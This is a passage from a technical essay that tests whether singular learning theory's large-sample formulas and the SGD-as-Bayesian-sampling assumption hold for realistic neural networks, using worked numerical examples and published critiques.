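If the losses differ, the favored solution depends on n. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a coefficient of 10, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 40. The accurate solution's lower loss gives it an advantage of 0.01n, but its higher coefficient adds a penalty of 30 log n. These are equal near n = 31,000, and the accurate solution is favored above that.

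At 20,000 examples, the simple solution is ahead by 97 in log odds, or about 10⁴² to 1, but by 40,000 the accurate one is ahead by 82. Around the crossing, the log odds shift by about 0.009 per example, so about 1,000 more examples change the odds from 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it. This is a Bayesian phase transition. The posterior moves almost all its weight from one region to another while n grows by about 3 per cent, even though both solutions existed from the start and neither has changed much.

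The calculation leaves out the bounded terms, which can move the crossing or eliminate it. If they add 100 more to the accurate solution's free energy than to the simple one's, the crossing moves to about 42,000 examples, and if they add 100 more to the simple one's, it moves to about 19,700. If they add over 210 more to the simple one's, the accurate solution has the lower free energy at every n and there is no transition.

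A gap of 210 is possible even in a term that theorists call bounded, because in a regular model the constant includes a contribution from each parameter. The two solutions here differ by the equivalent of 60 parameters, so a contribution of 3.5 from each would be enough. Murfet acknowledged the general problem in the AXRP interview, saying that nobody knows the lower-order terms and that in principle they could prevent the predicted transitions even in toy systems.

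### What the theorems assume

The examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, because the Gaussian behaviour of the sampling error depends on this. If a data set contains ten copies of every document, each document enters the formula as ten examples although nine carry no new information, so the true error will be higher than the formula predicts. Reinforcement learning violates the assumption more severely, since an agent's actions affect what it sees next. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning and to data that are not identically distributed, under conditions analogous to Watanabe's. This fills part of the gap Baker identified in 2023, although a free energy formula does not determine what values an agent will learn.

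The model's log-probabilities must be analytic in the parameters, meaning that a convergent power series reproduces them near every point. Otherwise Hironaka's theorem may not apply, and λ may not exist as a positive number. For example, the one-parameter loss exp(−1/w²), with the value 0 at w = 0, is smooth but so flat at zero that no power series centred there can describe it. If w ranges from −1 to 1, the loss is below 0.0001 on 33 per cent of the interval and below 0.00000001 on 23 per cent. This share shrinks more slowly than any positive power of the loss threshold.

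Networks with tanh units satisfy the condition, as do those with the smooth activation functions common in recent language models. ReLU networks do not, because ReLU has a corner at zero. Pepin Lehalleur thinks someone could rebuild the theory for piecewise analytic functions, but calls this technically daunting. The practical solution in the slides is to pretend everything is close enough to analytic, which seems to work well in experiments.

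Watanabe also requires the parameters to lie in a closed and bounded region. Without that limit, the loss may have no minimum. For example, a classifier that can get every answer right can often keep lowering its loss indefinitely by scaling up its last layer.

The prior must be positive near the optimal settings. If it is zero throughout a neighbourhood of them, the posterior is zero there too, however much data arrives. If it is zero only at the optimum itself, the formulas still hold, but with a different λ. For K = w², a flat prior gives λ = 1/2, while a prior proportional to |w| gives λ = 1. This matters for Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians like because it does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Watanabe notes that it is zero at singularities and that in singular models it makes λ at least d/2, so λ is no longer smaller than in the classical formula.

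The hardest condition to meet concerns how well the model matches the true distribution. The simplest version is realizability, which means that some parameter setting gives exactly the true distribution. Probably no language model satisfies this for human text. Watanabe's weaker alternative is relatively finite variance. For each example x, let f(x, w) be the log-probability that w₀ assigns to x minus the log-probability that w assigns to it. The average of f over the data distribution is K(w). The condition requires the average of f² to be at most a constant times K(w), so a setting whose average loss is close to that of w₀ must also have a similar loss to w₀ on individual examples.

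This holds automatically if the model is realizable or regular. Watanabe warns that if it is neither, the condition fails in general and the free energy can behave differently. A language model is singular and almost certainly not realizable, so someone would have to check the inequality directly. Wang and Yang observe that such conditions are often difficult to verify in practice.

For example, suppose a coin is fair but the model allows only a 40 or 60 per cent chance of heads. Both values are equally wrong, so K is zero for each, yet they give different probabilities to every toss. In 10,000 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from the number of tails by about 100, which shifts the log odds between the two values by about 40. The posterior will usually put almost all its probability on one of these wrong values, and which one depends only on chance.

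At that sample size, λ would have to differ by more than 4 to shift the odds as much. The random shift also grows with √n, while the effect of λ grows only with log n. Sampling noise therefore eventually outweighs the difference in λ if two solutions compute different functions with the same population loss, as rival solutions in a large network may well do. Internal model selection works cleanly when the solutions compute the same function, because their training losses are then identical.

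Finally, the theorems keep the number of parameters fixed while n grows. Developers usually enlarge their networks along with their data, and may use more parameters than examples. Wang and Yang point out that Watanabe's arguments do not apply directly when d is much larger than n. The remainder is bounded for each fixed model but can be larger for a larger one. In the example with a million parameters, λ log n is about 14,000. In a regular model of that size, one part of the constant term, (d/2)·log 2π, is about 920,000. A singular model may have a much smaller constant, but the theorem gives no upper limit for it.

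### An equality in the limit

Under all these conditions, the prediction formula holds in the limit, meaning that n times the average excess loss approaches λ as n grows without bound. The formula gives no margin of error for any finite n, so it is compatible with an excess loss of 0.001 or of 0.1 at a million examples. Experiments can test how quickly real models approach the limit. The formula also describes the posterior average, not the single network that SGD produces.

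The formula averages over both new inputs from the training distribution and training sets. As with the PAC bound, the average over inputs can be low even if the network fails disastrously on rare inputs. For any one training set, the excess loss varies randomly around λ/n by an amount that is also of order 1/n.

In leave-one-out cross-validation, the learner predicts each training example from all the others, and the average loss serves as an estimate of Gₙ. Watanabe proves that the excess of this estimate over Lₙ(w₀) and the true excess loss add up to 2λ/n, apart from terms that vanish faster than 1/n. The estimate is therefore right on average, but its excess tends to be lower for training sets where the true excess is higher. For example, if λ/n = 0.001, a training set with a cross-validation excess of 0.0005 has a true excess of about 0.0015.

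A guarantee would need an inequality that holds at a known n with a known probability. Pepin Lehalleur remarks that Watanabe's proofs do produce bounds for every n, but knew of nobody who had applied them. Wang and Yang take a different route. They study a tempered posterior, in which the loss carries less weight than usual, and assume that the random variation in excess loss is small wherever its average is small. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess loss, averaged over the posterior, is then at most

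(A/n)·(λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C)

The factor A depends on the range of the predictions and on the noise. C does not depend on n, but the general theorem does not give its value.

This is much closer to the form of a guarantee, although it still covers only average error on the training distribution. The numbers are less encouraging. For squared-error regression with predictions between −1 and 1 and noise of variance 1, the smallest A that the theorem allows is 144. With λ = 1,000 and a million examples, the λ log n term alone adds 1.99 to the bound, while the squared difference between any two predictions is at most 4. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take about 280 million examples.

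C could be a bigger problem. For matrix completion, the problem of filling in a matrix from some of its entries, Wang and Yang show that C grows no faster than H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm, where d₁ and d₂ are the dimensions of the matrix and H is the width of the hidden layer. For the 100-by-50-by-100 network, H²(d₁ + d₂) is 500,000, about 200 times the λ of 2,550 at rank 10. Unless C is far smaller than this estimate, it will outweigh the λ term at any realistic n, and the bound will depend more on the network's size than on its learning coefficient.

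## Whether the large-sample formulas hold at realistic sizes

Watanabe's formulas are exact only in the limit of infinite data, and the first premise is that they are accurate at the sizes developers work with. This could be false even if networks were perfect Bayesian learners, so this section assumes that training produces the posterior.

### How large a bounded term can be

The remainder Rₙ in the free energy formula does not grow with n, but it can still be large. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) uses the usual notation, O(1), which would be correct whether the remainder stayed near 0.1 or near ten million.

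In the earlier example, the more accurate solution becomes favoured over the simple one at about 31,000 examples if the bounded terms are ignored. If those terms favour the simple solution by 300, the crossover moves to about 63,000.

A gap of 300 can arise from ordinary prior widths and loss curvatures. Suppose the simple solution leaves 60 parameters entirely free, while the accurate one requires a specific value for each. Let each parameter have a uniform prior over an interval of width D, and let the excess loss be hw²/2 when one of them is off by w. Fixing that parameter adds ½ log n + log(D√(h/2π)) to the free energy. Over 60 parameters, the ½ log n terms add up to the accurate solution's penalty of 30 log n. The other term does not depend on n, so it belongs to Rₙ. With D = 20 and h = 350, it is 5 per parameter, or 300 in all.

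The prior affects this result, although it does not affect λ. Making the interval ten times as wide adds another 2.3 per parameter, which moves the crossing to about 78,000.

More data helps only slowly, because log n grows slowly. At ten trillion examples ½ log n is 15, so a bounded contribution of 5 per parameter is still a third of the supposedly dominant term. It would fall to a tenth at about 10⁴³ examples. The problem is worst for solutions with equal loss, because no term proportional to n separates them. With learning coefficients of 10 and 12 and a million examples, the formula favours the simpler solution by 28 in log odds, and an opposing gap of 28 in the bounded terms would cancel this advantage.

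### Nearly singular models

The coefficient itself can also mislead. Consider two parameters between −1 and 1, with the excess loss

K = w₁²w₂² + ε(w₁² + w₂²), where ε = 0.0001

The first term is the loss for the two crossing lines, with λ = 1/2 and m = 2. (Here ε is a fixed part of the loss, not a tolerance.) The second term has the form of weight decay, a penalty that engineers often add to the loss to keep parameters small. It raises the loss everywhere on the two lines except at the origin. Very close to the origin it outweighs the first term, since a product of four small numbers is much smaller than a product of two. The loss there is an ordinary bowl, so the true λ is 1 for any positive ε, however small. The second term changes the loss by at most 0.0002 on this square, but it doubles λ.

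With n examples, the posterior mostly occupies parameter settings where K is at most about 1/n. If K had only its second term, these settings would form a disc with a radius of about 1/√(nε). Within that disc, the first term can reach about 1/(nε)², which is negligible beside 1/n only if n is well above 1/ε². For ε = 0.0001, n must be well above 100 million.

The change is gradual. Ignoring sampling noise, the integral behind the free energy is very nearly ¼·√(π/n)·eᶻ·K₀(z) once n is well above 1/ε, where z = nε²/2 and K₀ is a Bessel function. This formula gives the rate at which the free energy rises per unit of log n, which approaches λ as n grows. The approximation does not yet hold at 10,000 examples, so a separate calculation covers that case.

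| Examples | Rise in free energy per unit of log n |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 |
| 1 million | 0.68 |
| 10 million | 0.77 |
| 100 million | 0.90 |
| 1 billion | 0.98 |

At a million examples, the free energy is 6.0 above that of a learner who knew the optimum from the start. The leading term of the correct formula, log n, gives 13.8. The leading terms for the exact crossing, ½ log n − log log n, give 4.3, which is closer even though they are for the wrong model. The correct formula also has a bounded term that approaches log(4ε/π), or about −9, as n grows. This limit goes to minus infinity as ε goes to zero, so the leading term omits a larger correction when the model is closer to singular.

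Watanabe's theorem supports a coefficient of 1, which is wrong for practical purposes. At a million examples, the useful value is 0.68, which no limit theorem supports.

A model without singularities can also give a low measured λ. Suppose a regular model has a million parameters between −1 and 1, and its loss curves strongly in 2,000 directions but has a curvature of only 10⁻¹² in the rest. The true λ is 500,000, but at n = 1,000,000 examples the free energy rises by only about 1,000 per unit of log n, because the other directions still barely affect the loss. The low-rank curvature that Watanabe reports in trained networks is therefore evidence that the effective number of parameters is low, but not that any singularity is exact.

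### Vaintrob's critique

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (Dmitry Vaintrob, 2025) develops this kind of worry into a general argument. Vaintrob, whose experiments had helped win Baker over to SLT, accepts that the theory is exact for any fixed network once n is large enough, but questions whether that regime is relevant to real networks.

Vaintrob first argues that exact singularity is a measure-zero property of a loss function, so almost any small disturbance destroys it. The disturbance could come from rounding errors, or from a network having to approximate a polynomial with units of another shape. Symmetries built into the architecture survive, but Vaintrob considers their effect small compared with the singularity-like effects that experiments find.

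The linear network from the previous section, with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 100 outputs, is an example. A matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and these factors are called its singular values. If the true matrix has ten large singular values and the rest are exactly zero, λ is 2,550. If 40 of the zeros become one part in a billion, λ rises to 3,750, even though no realistic amount of data would distinguish the two matrices. λ rises because the additional degeneracy is gone, leaving only the network's 2,500 symmetry directions.

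The error at finite n can also be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. An extreme example is a chain of 100 layers with one weight each, which multiplies its input by w₁w₂…w₁₀₀, when the correct output is always zero. The excess loss is the square of that product, up to a constant factor, so λ = 1/2 and m = 100. If each weight is a random number between −1 and 1, the product is typically about e⁻¹⁰⁰ in size. Almost every setting is therefore practically perfect, and the data can separate good settings from bad only once n is around e²⁰⁰, or 10⁸⁷. At a million examples, the true free energy above the optimum is almost exactly zero, while the large-sample formula, ½ log n − 99 log log n, gives −253. The true value cannot be negative, because no setting does better than the optimum.

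Nobody trains such a network, and Vaintrob concedes that such worst cases prove little. Many theories in physics work well at sizes where nobody can prove they should. Vaintrob concludes only that, for realistic models, appealing to the mathematical correctness of SLT is "true but boring", and that someone has to check the cases of interest. Vaintrob gives two such cases where the prediction fails.

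One example is a network that learns modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). Such networks can grok, which means they memorise the training examples first and generalise abruptly much later. Vaintrob cites an analysis based on mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the interactions among many neurons with their average effect. The analysis predicts that a Bayesian learner draws each neuron's incoming weights almost independently from one fixed distribution, and that the combined output is approximately right because the errors average out. According to Vaintrob, experiments confirm this. The free energy then comes mainly from a fixed contribution per neuron rather than from the neighbourhood of any singularity.

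Vaintrob also points out that the resulting coefficient is a numerical integral, whereas λ is always a fraction. This is weak evidence on its own, because the rates in the table above are not simple fractions either, even though they come from a model to which Watanabe's theorem applies. The stronger evidence is that no neighbourhood of a single solution controls the free energy. The mean-field result is also an idealisation, but it should hold as long as n is below some exponential in the number of neurons. Even if that exponential grew only as 1.1 to the power of the number of neurons, a network with 1,000 neurons would stay in the mean-field regime up to about 10⁴¹ examples.

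The other case concerns the weight matrices of real networks, each of which engineers sometimes approximate by a product of two thinner matrices, as in the fine-tuning method LoRA. Learning the two factors is a linear network problem, and Vaintrob says an exact formula gives the Bayesian answer from the singular values. Using SLT instead means keeping the large singular values and treating the small ones as zero. This works if a clear gap separates the two groups and the sample size n is large enough for every value above the gap to be detectable, but too small for any below it to be.

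Measured singular values have no such gap. Most of them roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th largest is proportional to i^(−α) with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. The n needed to detect a singular value depends on its square, and with α = 0.4 the squares of the 100th and 101st differ by only 0.8 per cent, so no n can be large enough for one and too small for the other. Vaintrob reports that even the power of n in SLT's prediction of the free energy is wrong. Vaintrob only outlines that calculation in the post, and acknowledges that LoRA may be a poor model of learning in general.

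Vaintrob is otherwise enthusiastic about the empirical work from Timaeus and thinks it measures real thermodynamic properties of the posterior, such as how the free energy responds to a change in temperature. These properties are meaningful whether or not a singularity is nearby. Vaintrob was milder in an earlier comment on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a 2023 post by the alignment researcher Joar Skalse, writing that realistic networks have enough data for measurements to detect approximate singularities. The two views are compatible if the measurements work for a different reason from the one the theorem gives, but in that case the theorem cannot be used to certify them.

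### Skalse on infinite data and sharp corners

Skalse's main objection was that a function with a low learning coefficient need not be simple, but two others concerned the large-data limit. The first is that classical results such as the PAC theorem already show that well-behaved learners generalise well with unlimited data, while their success with limited data still needs explaining. Skalse gives the example of a network with 500,000 parameters that learns to recognise handwritten digits from 50,000 images, whereas one would expect a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points to predict new points very badly.

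This understates Watanabe's result, which shows how fast error falls as well as that it falls. In the digits example, the classical excess loss d/(2n) is 5, whereas λ/n would be 0.02 if λ were 1,000. But the theorem does not bound the terms it omits when there are ten times as many parameters as examples, so the figure of 0.02 is an extrapolation into the regime that Skalse wanted a theory to cover.

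Skalse also objected to the claim that the most singular points eventually dominate the posterior. If that claim held, safety researchers could study a few special points instead of the whole parameter space. Skalse argued that the claim depends on having both infinite data and an analytic loss, and illustrated this with a random walk over two parameters.

Suppose the loss is min(|x|, |y|), with x and y between −1 and 1. It has two valleys of constant width, with V-shaped sides, that cross at the origin. Of the settings whose loss is below some small tolerance, only about 10 per cent have both x and y within 0.1 of zero. That is about twice the share around other points in the valleys, but a random walk among the low-loss settings would still spend about 90 per cent of its time away from the origin. These proportions stay about the same as the tolerance shrinks.

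If the loss is x²y², which is analytic, the valleys widen towards the crossing, and in the limit of infinitely many examples nearly all the low-loss settings lie close to it. Convergence is again very slow. Among settings with a loss below 1/n, where n is the number of examples, the share within the same small square is 42 per cent when n is a million and 69 per cent when n is a trillion. So even where the theorem applies, most low-loss settings at a million examples are away from the singular point.

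The loss of a ReLU network is not analytic, but Skalse did not consider this a serious problem by itself, since analytic functions can approximate ReLU closely. The approximation becomes a problem only as n grows large, when the posterior becomes narrower than the rounded corner of the approximate ReLU and the learning coefficient can depend on the choice of rounding. At moderate n the rounding hardly matters, but the limit theorem does not apply.

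### Whether experiments can settle it

Murfet largely agreed with Skalse about the limit. He replied that he had often said SLT was not yet a theory of deep learning, and that the relevance of infinite data was one of the main open questions. He thought researchers have to test by experiment whether an asymptotic formula is valid at a given size. The free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in a toy model, but he considered it an open question whether it would stay useful for large language models.

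In the same discussion, Murfet distinguished two puzzles that people often confuse. The first is how models with so many parameters can generalise at all, given that classical formulas penalise every parameter. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on real data. Murfet thought SLT came close to solving the first, provided that someone could justify the large-sample limit, the condition of relatively finite variance and the step from Bayesian learning to SGD. He did not think it solved the second.

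The argument resumed in 2026 in the comments on the post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. One commenter asked whether SLT had already explained why networks with more parameters than they need generalise. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, answered that SLT covers only a special case of Bayesian learning. He added that it shows that the priors of neural networks strongly favour some solutions, but not why those solutions are good. Another commenter, a collaborator of Vaintrob's, objected that letting the number of examples n go to infinity is the opposite of having more parameters than data, and a strange way to study generalisation, which is about guessing correctly from few examples.

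Murfet called this an oversimplification. Much of the difficult mathematics in SLT deals with the gap between the training loss and the population loss, which exists at every finite n. SLT uses the population loss, which is an average, but that does not make it a theory of infinite data. Watanabe's textbooks contain many examples where the geometry of the population loss visibly governs generalisation at modest n. Murfet accepted, as he had on AXRP, that the neglected lower-order terms might matter more than the ones kept. But similar approximations throughout applied mathematics and physics carry the same risk and have been very successful.

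Vaintrob's collaborator then narrowed the dispute to whether, when two functions fit all the data so far, the difference in their posterior weight comes mainly from the leading terms or from the terms that SLT treats as small. The collaborator guessed that networks usually start to generalise correctly at a much smaller n than is required for the leading terms to dominate, with weak confidence for Bayesian networks in general, fairly strong confidence for networks with somewhat more parameters than they need, and strong confidence for extremely wide ones. The collaborator also thought that theory could help settle the question by estimating the neglected terms or working out particular cases. They believed that a proof of generalisation for some priors was within reach without using local geometry, but the proof was incomplete and unpublished.

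The 60-parameter example suggests that whether the formulas hold depends on the case. With a million examples, its leading term was 7 per parameter and its bounded term was 5, so neither was negligible. In the LoRA case, the expansion fails altogether if Vaintrob's calculation is right.

Murfet's comparison with physics is a reasonable defence of the research, but it is not enough to support a guarantee. An engineer who relies on an approximation can often calculate the next term and see that it is small, but nobody can do that here for a large network. If only experiments can show where the formula works, then anyone who applies it to a new network is assuming that the network is similar enough to the ones already tested, which could be good enough for a diagnostic.

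### Bounds without the limit

A proof could avoid the large-sample limit altogether, as Wang and Yang's bound does. Theirs is a PAC-Bayes bound, a type based mainly on the prior weight of the nearly optimal parameter settings. The learning coefficient is used only to estimate that weight.

A bound could instead use the weight of the nearly optimal settings at the actual sample size. In the nearly singular example, about 0.27 per cent of the square has an excess loss below one in a million. The negative logarithm of that share is 5.9, which could replace λ log n, or 13.8, in a bound for a million examples. This bound doesn't require an exact singularity or depend on which coefficient is the true one. If someone could identify only half of the nearly optimal settings, the bound would still be valid, and the 5.9 would rise by only 0.7.

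For a large network, it is hard to show that a region has this much weight, because the region lies in a space of perhaps a trillion dimensions and the population loss is unknown. Some PAC-Bayes bounds use the training loss instead, which can be measured. Sampling near a trained network can help estimate the weight, but a guarantee needs a proven lower bound.

Such a bound would also describe predictions averaged over many networks, while developers deploy one network. For a single network drawn at random from the posterior, Murfet gives the expected excess loss in the limit as (λ + ν)/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much predictions vary across the posterior. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, λ and ν are both d/2, so a single draw has twice the expected excess loss of the averaged prediction. In singular models λ and ν can differ, and *Singular Fluctuation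 as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* notes that ν lacks the well-developed algebraic interpretation that λ has. So even in the limit, knowing λ exactly would not be enough to predict the expected excess loss of a single draw.

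## Whether stochastic gradient descent behaves like Bayesian sampling

The second premise is that SGD ends up in roughly the regions of parameter space that the posterior favours. If it doesn't, even an exact formula for the posterior could give wrong predictions about the network that a developer deploys.

### Why a training run differs from the posterior

The posterior favours regions with low free energy wherever they lie, but a run of SGD can settle in one only if it gets there before training stops. In one idealised case, this difference would disappear with enough time. Each SGD step follows the slope of the full training loss Lₙ(w), plus an error. This error, called gradient noise, arises because each batch is only a sample of the data. The idealised case assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the parameters w, with variance c per example.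 If the learning rate η (the step size) is small and each batch has B examples, the parameters after a very long run follow a distribution proportional to exp(−2B·Lₙ(w)/(ηc)). With a flat prior, this is a tempered posterior in which 2B/(ηc) replaces the number of examples.

With B = 100, η = 0.02 and c = 1, that number is 10,000, even if the training set has a million examples. In the earlier example, the posterior switches from a simple solution to a more accurate one at about 31,000 examples, so this run would still favour the simple solution. Matching the ordinary posterior for a million examples would require a learning rate of 0.0002.

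Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, described this correspondence, which requires the covariance of the gradients to be constant and the same in all directions. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, studied SGD with a constant learning rate, which moves toward an optimum and then fluctuates around it. They used these fluctuations to approximate the posterior with little computation. Their analysis requires the loss to be bowl-shaped around the optimum, and the loss of a singular network is not. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) still treats SGD as a sampler in this way, assuming that the noise changes only slowly across parameter space.

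In practice, gradient noise varies with position and direction. Near an optimum, it is often roughly proportional to the curvature of the loss, so it is weakest along the flat directions that distinguish singular models.

Time is a separate obstacle because, even with ideal noise, the wait to cross a loss barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height. In the example above, each extra 0.0001 of loss multiplies the wait by e. If the loss must rise by 0.01 along every route between two regions, the wait is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times longer than it would be without the barrier.

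### Counting the functions that SGD finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared stochastic gradient descent with Bayesian sampling. In their main test, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They trained it on 10,000 images a million times, each time from a random starting point. They stopped each run as soon as the network classified every training image correctly, then recorded its labels for 100 test images. They counted each of the roughly 10³⁰ possible ways to label those images as a different function. For the Bayesian comparison, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which describes a Bayesian network of infinite width.

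SGD and Bayesian sampling both found the same 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian samples. For the most common functions, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten, which is close given that the average function has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. SGD's average test error was 1.88 per cent, compared with 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process. The probabilities also correlated well for other data sets and network designs, and for several other optimisers.

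The agreement broke down when Mingard and colleagues gave 20 per cent of the training images random labels. The functions that both methods found then accounted for 99.3 per cent of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3 per cent of the optimiser's, and test error was 13.4 per cent for the optimiser compared with 5.8 per cent for Bayesian sampling. Their heuristic explanation is that, with clean labels, some functions occupy vastly more of parameter space than others, and a training run is most likely to reach one of these. Random labels shrink the differences, so the details of the optimiser start to matter. This explanation does not require SGD to reach a steady state, so it fits their experiment, which stopped each run when it first reached perfect training accuracy.

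This evidence is only indirectly relevant to SLT, because the experiment compared functions rather than neighbourhoods in parameter space and did not use the learning coefficient. The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting rare behaviour. It counted two networks as the same function if they agreed on the 100 test images, even if one of them failed badly on some unusual input, and a million runs would probably miss an outcome that occurs once in a billion.

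### Slow diffusion late in training

In *Almost Bayesian*, Max Hennick and Stijn De Baerdemacker tried to extend the theory to singular networks using the physics of diffusion through porous materials. A particle diffusing in open space typically travels a distance proportional to √t in time t. Hennick and De Baerdemacker found that a network's weights often move faster than this early in training and more slowly later. They describe the slow phase with a diffusion equation that has a fractional time derivative, which makes the process depend on its past.

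They compare the low-loss settings to the pores in a rock. The volume of these settings shrinks as ε^λ, so they treat λ as the fractal dimension of the pore space. A second number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how much of that space SGD explores, and the volume it visits in t steps grows as t^(d_s/2). A known relation for porous media then gives the distance travelled as t^(d_s/(2λ)). For TinyStories-1M, a small language model, they estimated λ at 32 and d_s at 21.4, which makes the exponent about 0.33. Moving ten times as far would therefore take about 1,000 times as many steps, compared with 100 times as many in ordinary diffusion.

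Where SGD settles depends on an effective diffusion coefficient D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s), which acts as a temperature and is calculated from λ, d_s and a chosen length scale ξ. Within a region where D is constant, SGD's steady-state distribution is proportional to exp(−L(w)/D), where L is the training loss, with a friction constant set to 1. Raising this to the power mD, where m is the number of examples, and multiplying by the prior gives the Bayesian posterior. SGD therefore samples a tempered posterior, at a temperature that reflects how easily it can move around the region.

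The result requires D, and in effect λ, to be constant across the region. It describes how SGD spreads out within one region, whereas SLT's predictions about model selection and phase transitions compare regions with different λ. The steady state also may not exist. Hennick and De Baerdemacker show that even a small constant drift of the weights rules it out, and the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *Almost Bayesian* adds the words "if it exists".

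A more serious problem is that the derivation starts from noise proportional to the curvature, which is close to zero in most directions, and then replaces it with noise of equal strength in all directions. The proof assumes large batches or a small learning rate and shows that the difference between the two kinds of noise becomes arbitrarily small, but it does this by shrinking the noise itself. If the noise has strength 1 in one direction and 0 in another, dividing both by a thousand leaves the noise just as uneven, and SGD still has no noise to move it in the second direction.

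The experiments are stronger evidence for slow diffusion than for the role of λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker predict that d_s never exceeds λ at long times, and this holds for most of the networks they trained with SGD. However, they calculate d_s by measuring the exponent of the distance travelled and multiplying it by 2λ. This makes d_s less than λ whenever the exponent is below 1/2, so any positive value of λ would give the same test result. In 50 runs of one network on handwritten digits, the estimates of λ were all between 18.4 and 23.8, but d_s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5, so whatever limits SGD's movement there varies far more between runs than λ does.

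A power law with an exponent of 0.004 fitted the distance almost perfectly for two image networks. With that exponent, the distance grows by only about 3 per cent over 2,000 steps, and a smooth curve that rises so little is easy to fit with a power law. The networks had already been trained with another optimiser, and the SGD phase used a learning rate of only 0.00001.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the steady state directly by training a small network from 500 random starts to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and approximated the posterior with SGLD, a form of gradient descent with added noise. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did, but after tempering with ξ = 0.5 the two distributions almost matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. They selected ξ by checking how well different values fitted, which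 makes the match less impressive. They also started the posterior sampler from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ. A region that SGD could not reach would probably have been missing from both distributions, so the experiment could not show how much of the posterior SGD misses.

### Drift toward more singular solutions

Martin Larsson, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, studied movement between parts of parameter space with different learning coefficients. The model is the idealised one from the start of this section, with equal noise in all directions:

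dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB

V is the loss on a fixed training set, which is zero at every perfect solution, and B is random (Brownian) motion. A large β corresponds to a small learning rate. The process starts at a perfect solution, and for large β it wanders along the set of perfect solutions while staying very close to it. Its long-run distribution is familiar, so the path it takes to get there is of more interest.

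The loss V = x₁⁴x₂² (k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1 in Larsson's notation) is zero on both axes. Near a point on the x₁-axis away from the origin, the loss grows like x₂², so the local learning coefficient is 1/2. Near any point on the x₂-axis, including the origin, the coefficient is 1/4, so the x₂-axis is more singular.

Suppose the process starts on the x₁-axis at x₁ = 1. The noise makes x₂ fluctuate rapidly around zero, which keeps βV at an average of 1/2. The slope of V in the x₁ direction is 4V/x₁, so these fluctuations push x₁ toward zero with an average drift of −2/x₁, which grows without limit as x₁ shrinks. The expected time to reach zero from a starting value x₁ is x₁²/2, or half a unit of time in this example. In Larsson's scaling, that is 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 500,000 at 0.001.

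Once the process reaches the origin, it stays on the x₂-axis. There, x₁ is now the fluctuating variable, βV averages 1/4, and x₂ has a drift of only −1/(2x₂). This drift is weak enough for the process to keep moving along the axis and through the origin, but in the limit it never returns to the x₁-axis. The loss is zero on both axes, so it doesn't favor either. The noise creates the preference by pushing the process toward places where the valley of low loss is wider.

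For a general analytic loss, Larsson divides the perfect solutions into parts according to λ and the multiplicity m. The main theorem shows that, for each part, the rescaled Dirichlet form, an energy-like expression that determines how a random process moves, approaches a limit. That limit defines a process that can leave its part only by moving to a more singular one or by leaving the domain under study. This suggests that the noisy dynamics move to increasingly singular solutions, ending at the most singular one reachable by a continuous path of perfect solutions. If a still more singular solution lay beyond a barrier, the posterior would eventually concentrate there, but the limiting process would never reach it.

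Larsson has not proved that the noisy process converges to this limit, or that the motions on the separate parts join into a single process. The theorem allows for weight decay, but it requires equal noise in all directions and an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks. It also concerns the loss on a fixed sample, whereas Watanabe's λ comes from the population loss. A network that has memorised its training set can also have zero loss on that sample, so a drift toward the most singular zero-loss solution may not lead to one that generalises.

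### When the noise vanishes

Small experiments show that SGD's behavior depends heavily on the kind of noise. Corlouer (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, ran SGD on models with one or two parameters. Each model multiplies its input by a polynomial Q(w), and the correct multiplier is zero, so the excess loss is proportional to Q². At a perfect solution, the gradient noise is proportional to the slope of Q, so it vanishes where the slope is zero.

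The first model had the loss (w+1.8)²(w−1.8)⁴, with an ordinary minimum at −1.8 and a more singular one at 1.8. Nearly all of 10,000 runs ended up at the singular minimum within 500 steps, as SLT would predict for the posterior, but seemingly for a different reason. Runs escaped the ordinary minimum only when the learning rate was above about 0.007 or, when the distance between the minima was varied, when each minimum lay more than about 1.6 from zero. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. For the loss as written, that happens at a learning rate of about 0.006, or at a distance of about 1.58 from zero if the rate is 0.01. So the runs probably left the ordinary minimum because it was too sharp for the step size, and would have stayed there at a lower learning rate. Engel, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, studies this effect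 in general and characterises which global minima are stable under SGD.

SGD did not move to the more singular minimum when both minima were flat. With the loss (w−w₀)⁶(w+w₀)⁴, the learning coefficient is 1/6 at w₀ and 1/4 at −w₀, so the posterior eventually concentrates at w₀. No run that began near −w₀ left that region during the experiment, with or without momentum (which carries over part of the previous step).

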